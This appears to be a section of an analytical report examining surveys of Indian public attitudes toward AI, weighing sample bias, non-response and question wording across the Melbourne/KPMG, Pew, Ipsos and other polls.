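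A more mundane explanation is that some people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey puts to them. This could explain India's lower figure on the need for regulation if respondents saw a statement such as "regulation is not needed" and the researchers reversed the percentages afterwards. The reported results suggest that this may have happened. Gillespie and colleagues report that 71% of respondents in the 17 countries agreed in 2024 that regulation is needed, but they also report an average answer of 2.6. On a seven-point scale where agreement starts at 5, the average cannot fall below 3.8 if 71% of people choose 5 or higher. The two numbers would be compatible if only the percentages had been reversed. A habit of agreeing would then push India's figure down on this question and up on nearly all the others, which is the pattern in the results.

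The low average could also be a misprint, or the scores could have been reversed for some other reason. The report gives the wording as "Regulation of AI is needed". Indians were also no more likely than others to agree that AI was manipulating elections or that online content was hard to trust, which is some evidence against a general habit of agreeing. Still, the 48% is a weak basis for claiming that Indians oppose AI regulation. The 87% who want action on misinformation were answering a more concrete question, and their answer matches the one people gave everywhere else.

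### Who the Indian respondents were

In the Indian sample, 47% had an undergraduate degree and 40% had a postgraduate degree. The combined share of 87% was the highest of any country in the survey, where the average was 51% and the United States had 56%. Only a small minority of Indian adults are graduates. About 1% of the sample, or roughly ten people, had no more than a lower secondary education. Dividing them among the four kinds of AI leaves two or three people per kind to represent a very large part of the country.

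Other answers confirm that the group was unusual. About 64% said they had taken a university course in AI or a related field, or received other AI training, compared with 39% globally. Among those with jobs, 94% said their organisation used AI. That may be accurate for office workers in Bengaluru or Gurugram, but it cannot be accurate for India's whole workforce, which includes so many farmers, labourers and street traders.

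Gillespie and colleagues compared their samples with education data, mainly from the OECD, and found that the samples from emerging economies tended to contain too many graduates. They add that online respondents in these countries are commonly younger, richer and more urban than the population as a whole. They report that the differences between countries remained when they controlled for age and education.

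To control for education, the researchers used the answers of graduates and non-graduates to estimate how much trust varies with education. They then adjusted each country's average to roughly what it would be if all the countries had the same educational mix, and the countries still differed. This is evidence that Indians on online panels trust AI more than, say, Finns of similar age and education on such panels, and it makes the gap harder to explain by university degrees.

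But the adjustment can only draw on people who took the survey. The Indian sample included about 130 non-graduates, all of whom had internet access and had joined a survey panel. They may well have more in common with the graduates surveyed than with non-graduates who have never used the internet. Giving their answers more weight would make the sample look more representative of India, but it would still leave out people who have never been online. The controls also left out income and AI training, which the researchers found had the strongest and most consistent links with attitudes to AI. High earners were about twice as likely to trust AI as low earners.

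The more people the panel fails to represent, the further its result could be from the national figure. Suppose, for illustration, that respondents like these stand for a fifth of Indian adults. If 76% of that fifth trust AI, they make up 15% of all adults. The national figure could then be anywhere from 15%, if nobody else trusts AI, to 95%, if everybody else does. Neither extreme is likely, but nothing in the survey narrows the range. Many of the missing people may have no view, since the Pew Research Center, which sent interviewers to people's homes, found that many Indians had never heard of AI.

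The survey is therefore best read as a study of educated, connected Indians. That group is worth studying because it probably includes many of the people who build AI products, write about them and use them at work. The survey is less useful for judging how a villager in Uttar Pradesh would react to a phone call in a cloned voice.

### Less optimism than in 2022

In 2022, 75% of Indians were willing to trust AI, and in 2024 it was 76%, but the 2024 figure includes generative AI, which the 2022 survey did not ask about. For a fairer comparison, Gillespie and colleagues left out the respondents assigned to generative AI and used only questions that were the same or nearly the same in both years.

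| Average answer in India | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh risks (out of 7) | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Willingness to rely on AI (out of 7) | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| AI systems are trustworthy (out of 7) | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Concern about risks (out of 5) | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Worry about AI (out of 5) | 2.6 | 2.8 |

The biggest change was in the share of Indians who thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, which fell from 72% to 55%. India and Brazil had the two largest drops among the 17 countries. Worry rose less in India than elsewhere; the average for all 17 countries went from 2.6 to 3.0. The share of Indian employees who used AI at work at all rose from 89% to 96%.

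The deepfakes of 2024 may not explain this change, even though the two surveys fell on either side of the general election. Belief that AI's benefits outweigh its risks fell in 15 of the 17 countries, and ChatGPT also came out between the surveys, just after the first. The researchers suggest that wider use made people more aware of AI's errors and limits. The two surveys also sampled different people, so some of the smaller changes may reflect who took part.

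The 2025 report appears to be the latest edition. Gillespie and colleagues' page on the study at Melbourne Business School still presented it in June 2026. The report's Indian figures date from the winter of 2024–25, before the Bihar campaign and the 2026 labelling rules.

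## How Indian concern about AI compares with concern elsewhere

In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 19% of Indians. Among the countries surveyed, only South Korea had a lower share (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*).

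Pew interviewed people in their homes, so those without internet access could take part. Interviewers spoke to 3,545 adults in 12 languages between 7 February and 21 April, according to Pew Research Center's *Country-Specific Methodology* (2025). They visited 350 villages and town wards, and a computer randomly picked one adult in each household. The 350 included 100 extra places in majority-Muslim areas, and Pew weighted the answers to match the national population. The survey left out five small north-eastern states, two island territories and anywhere that bad weather or insecurity made unreachable. Its margin of error is 2.9 percentage points, roughly that of a simple random sample of 1,100 people, because clustering and weighting reduce precision.

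Interviewers explained that AI is designed to learn tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures, and then asked how much people had heard or read about it. In India, 14% had heard a lot, 32% a little and 35% nothing at all, while 19% gave no answer. At least 46% of Indians had heard of AI, compared with 95% of Americans. The true Indian share could be as high as 65% but is probably lower, because older Indians were less likely both to answer and to have heard a lot. The gap was also wide among people under 35, with 19% of Indians and 60% of Americans that age having heard a lot about AI.

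### How much of the gap comes from people with no view

When asked how AI made them feel, 26% of Indians gave no answer, the largest share of any country. The table compares India with three rich countries and four other middle-income ones. The last column excludes people who gave no answer.

| Country | Had heard of AI | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer | More concerned, among those who answered |
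|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 95% | 50% | 38% | 10% | 1% | 51% |
| Germany | 96% | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% | 29% |
| South Korea | 78% | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% | 16% |
| Brazil | 69% | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% | 51% |
| Nigeria | 61% | 24% | 36% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Indonesia | 54% | 32% | 49% | 14% | 5% | 34% |
| Kenya | 48% | 31% | 43% | 17% | 10% | 34% |
| India | 46% | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% | 26% |

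Among Indians who answered, about 26% (19 of every 74) were mainly concerned. Counting only people who answered narrows the gap with the United States from 31 points to 25, so missing answers account for about a fifth of the original gap. This calculation assumes that those who did not answer would have responded in the same proportions as those who did. Even if all of them had been mainly concerned, India's share would have been 45%, still below the American figure.

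A harder problem is that many respondents knew little about AI. Some 74% of Indians reported a feeling about it, but only 46% said they had heard of it. At least 28% of the sample were therefore reacting to little more than the interviewer's description. Their answers may be close to guesses, and people who are guessing can easily pick a middle option such as "equally concerned and excited".

Pew's totals imply that at most 41% of Indians who had heard of AI were mainly concerned about it, since 19% of all Indians surveyed were mainly concerned and 46% had heard of AI. A similar calculation shows that at least 47% of Americans who had heard of AI were mainly concerned. Sampling error could narrow this gap, but the Indian maximum rests on the extreme assumption that nobody who hadn't heard of AI was mainly concerned about it. It is therefore fairly safe to say that Indians who had heard of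 AI were less concerned than Americans who had, but the size of the difference is much less certain.

Low awareness of AI does not reliably go with low concern. Kenyans and Indonesians had heard about as little of AI as Indians but were more concerned, while South Koreans had heard much more and were less concerned. The way Pew collected the answers probably doesn't explain the pattern either. Indians were interviewed at home and might have been reluctant to sound negative to a visitor, while most Americans answered online. But Brazilians were also interviewed at home, and they were about as concerned as Americans.

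Although Indians were less concerned about AI in Pew's survey, they were not unusually excited about it. Only 16% were mainly excited, which was the median for the 25 countries. Among Indians who answered, 78% were at least as concerned as they were excited, compared with 89% of Americans. These figures help to reconcile Pew's result with the Melbourne and KPMG survey, in which Indians were as concerned about bad outcomes as people elsewhere but expected more benefits. Someone who worries about fraud and is excited about translation software would count as concerned in the Melbourne survey and as "equally both" in Pew's.

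### How 92% can use AI when 46% have heard of it

In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 92% of Indian respondents used AI at least semi-regularly. That survey finished in mid-January 2025 and Pew's began three weeks later, so a change in India does not explain the contrast between the two.

The two figures describe different people. Even if everyone who uses AI would say they had heard of it, the results would contradict each other only if people like the Melbourne respondents made up more than half of Indian adults, because 92% of one half is 46%. That is very unlikely, since most of those respondents were graduates. If such people were a fifth of adults, the 92% who use AI would be about 18% of all adults, well within Pew's 46%.

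How far the interview method and the questions widened the gap can only be inferred. People on online panels may be more willing to try a chatbot than neighbours with the same schooling. Pew's question also depended on people recognising the term "artificial intelligence", which someone who dictates messages to a phone every day may not connect with what they are doing. A voter could have received a phone call in a politician's cloned voice in 2024 and truthfully told Pew a year later that they had heard nothing about AI. Pew's 46% therefore measures familiarity with the idea of AI, and contact with the technology may well have been more widespread. Researchers would have to ask both kinds of sample the same questions to separate these effects.

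### Trust in India to regulate AI

Pew also asked how much people trusted several countries and the European Union to regulate AI effectively. In India, 89% trusted their own country to do so, the highest share in the survey, followed by Indonesia at 74% and Israel at 72%. The gap was wider for "a lot" of trust, which 71% of Indians had in their own country, compared with no more than 39% of people in any other country surveyed.

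Only 6% of Indians were unsure or refused to answer, though more than half did not report having heard of AI. At least 43% of the sample must therefore have trusted India to regulate AI without reporting that they had heard of it. These people were very unlikely to have been assessing AI policy, and India had few binding AI rules to assess at the time.

Indians' trust in other regulators varied, with 64% trusting the United States, 44% the European Union and 27% China. These answers seem to reflect opinions of the countries themselves. Poushter and colleagues found that in all 25 countries surveyed, people who viewed China favourably were more likely to trust it on AI. In 19 countries, but not in India, people who were excited about AI were also more likely to trust their own country to regulate it than people who were concerned about it. India's result would be consistent with trust having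 little to do with AI, but only 4% of Indians expressed distrust in their own country, which left little room for a difference to appear.

In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were more trusting than other people. Party loyalty cannot be the main explanation in India, because far more than 4% of voters had opposed the governing coalition less than a year earlier. The question named India, not its government, so an opposition voter could easily answer out of national pride. Another result from the same survey suggests broad goodwill. Only 9% of Indians said their compatriots had bad morals, compared with 53% of Americans, according to ThePrint's *Americans judge compatriots harshest, Pew survey finds. Indians are kinder*.

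However, 73% of Indian respondents in the Melbourne and KPMG survey thought current safeguards were adequate, and those respondents knew a good deal about AI, so trust in Indian regulation is not just a product of unfamiliarity. But when Ipsos (2025), a market research company, asked Indians about the government specifically, 65% trusted it to regulate AI responsibly. The samples differ too much to attribute the whole drop from Pew's 89% to the wording. Still, it seems best to read Pew's figure as mostly a measure of confidence in India, which partly reflects approval of its government and, to a small extent, any view of AI rules.

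### Surveys since spring 2025

The latest Ipsos AI Monitor covered 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April 2026, with about 1,000 online respondents in India. Of the Indian respondents, 79% said AI products made them excited, 63% said the products made them nervous, and about 80% thought they had more benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos, 2026). Across all the countries Ipsos surveyed in 2025, 59% of respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The head of Ipsos India acknowledged that the Indian results reflect a "higher socio economic class" and a more urban view.

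Ipsos found that 63% of Indians were nervous about AI, while Pew found that 19% were mainly concerned, but the two surveys asked different questions. Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement. Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately, so people can agree with both, and at least 42% of its Indian respondents must have done so. Mixed feelings were therefore common even among well-off Indians online.

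Excitement about AI among Indians is up from 65% in 2025 in Ipsos's figures, but this looks more like the result of a change in who took the survey or how they took it than a rapid change in opinion. Agreement also rose by 13 points or more on statements that have little in common, while nervousness barely changed. The share who trusted AI not to discriminate went from 67% to 80%, the share who expected it to help the economy from 49% to 65%, and the share who wanted companies to disclose their use of it from 67% to 83%.

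Two-thirds of the internet users surveyed in India agreed that AI might replace their jobs, compared with about half in the United States and China, according to S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026). In the Ipsos survey, 58% of Indians thought AI could replace their role. Expecting this is not quite the same as fearing it, but the results suggest that connected Indians have thought about the costs of AI and are optimistic anyway.

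Pew interviewed Indians face to face again in spring 2026 (Pew Research Center, *India and Pakistan*, 2026). Its global AI study from that year covered 37 countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that awareness had grown, and that concern had grown in some places and was especially widespread in high-income countries. People in high-income countries were also more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect job losses (Southern, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*, 2026). India's low concern in 2025 fits that general pattern, but the 2025 results for Brazil and South Korea show that income is a poor predictor of opinion in any one country.

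Pew Research Center (2026) warns that some of its 2023 Indian data is not directly comparable with its 2026 survey because the share of people who gave no answer differed so much. The same problem could easily affect comparisons of Indian opinion on AI over time. If half of the 26% who gave no answer in 2025 later formed a view, the share of Indians who were mainly concerned would probably rise even if nobody else changed their mind.

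Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that 52% of Americans were mainly concerned about AI in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. Even the 2021 figure is well above the 26% found among Indians who answered in 2025. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five differently worded surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. Indian results depend far more on the survey. Concern and excitement were nearly level in Pew's household interviews, while excitement was well ahead in Ipsos's online sample.

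Question wording affects results in other countries too. The polling company Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries in 2026 (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In Pew's 2025 survey, people who were mainly excited outnumbered those mainly concerned only in Israel and South Korea. The surveys covered different countries, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many people who like AI on balance also have worries, and mention them when the question allows it.

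### Loss of control and extinction

None of these Pew, Ipsos or S&P Global figures measures whether Indians expect people to lose control of AI, or AI to cause human extinction. Pew's question about daily life is a poor substitute. A farmer who likes an app that identifies crop disease might still think that much more powerful systems could be catastrophic, but could not express that by choosing between excitement and concern.

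Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) argue that India has more immediate concerns than the existential fears behind calls for a slowdown. India does not build the most advanced systems, so in their view wider adoption and its consequences matter more for now. This is a judgement about national priorities, not a finding about public opinion. Polling Indians about existential fears would be difficult because so many had not heard of AI in 2025. Interviewers would have to describe the technology and the danger first, and many answers would depend on the description.
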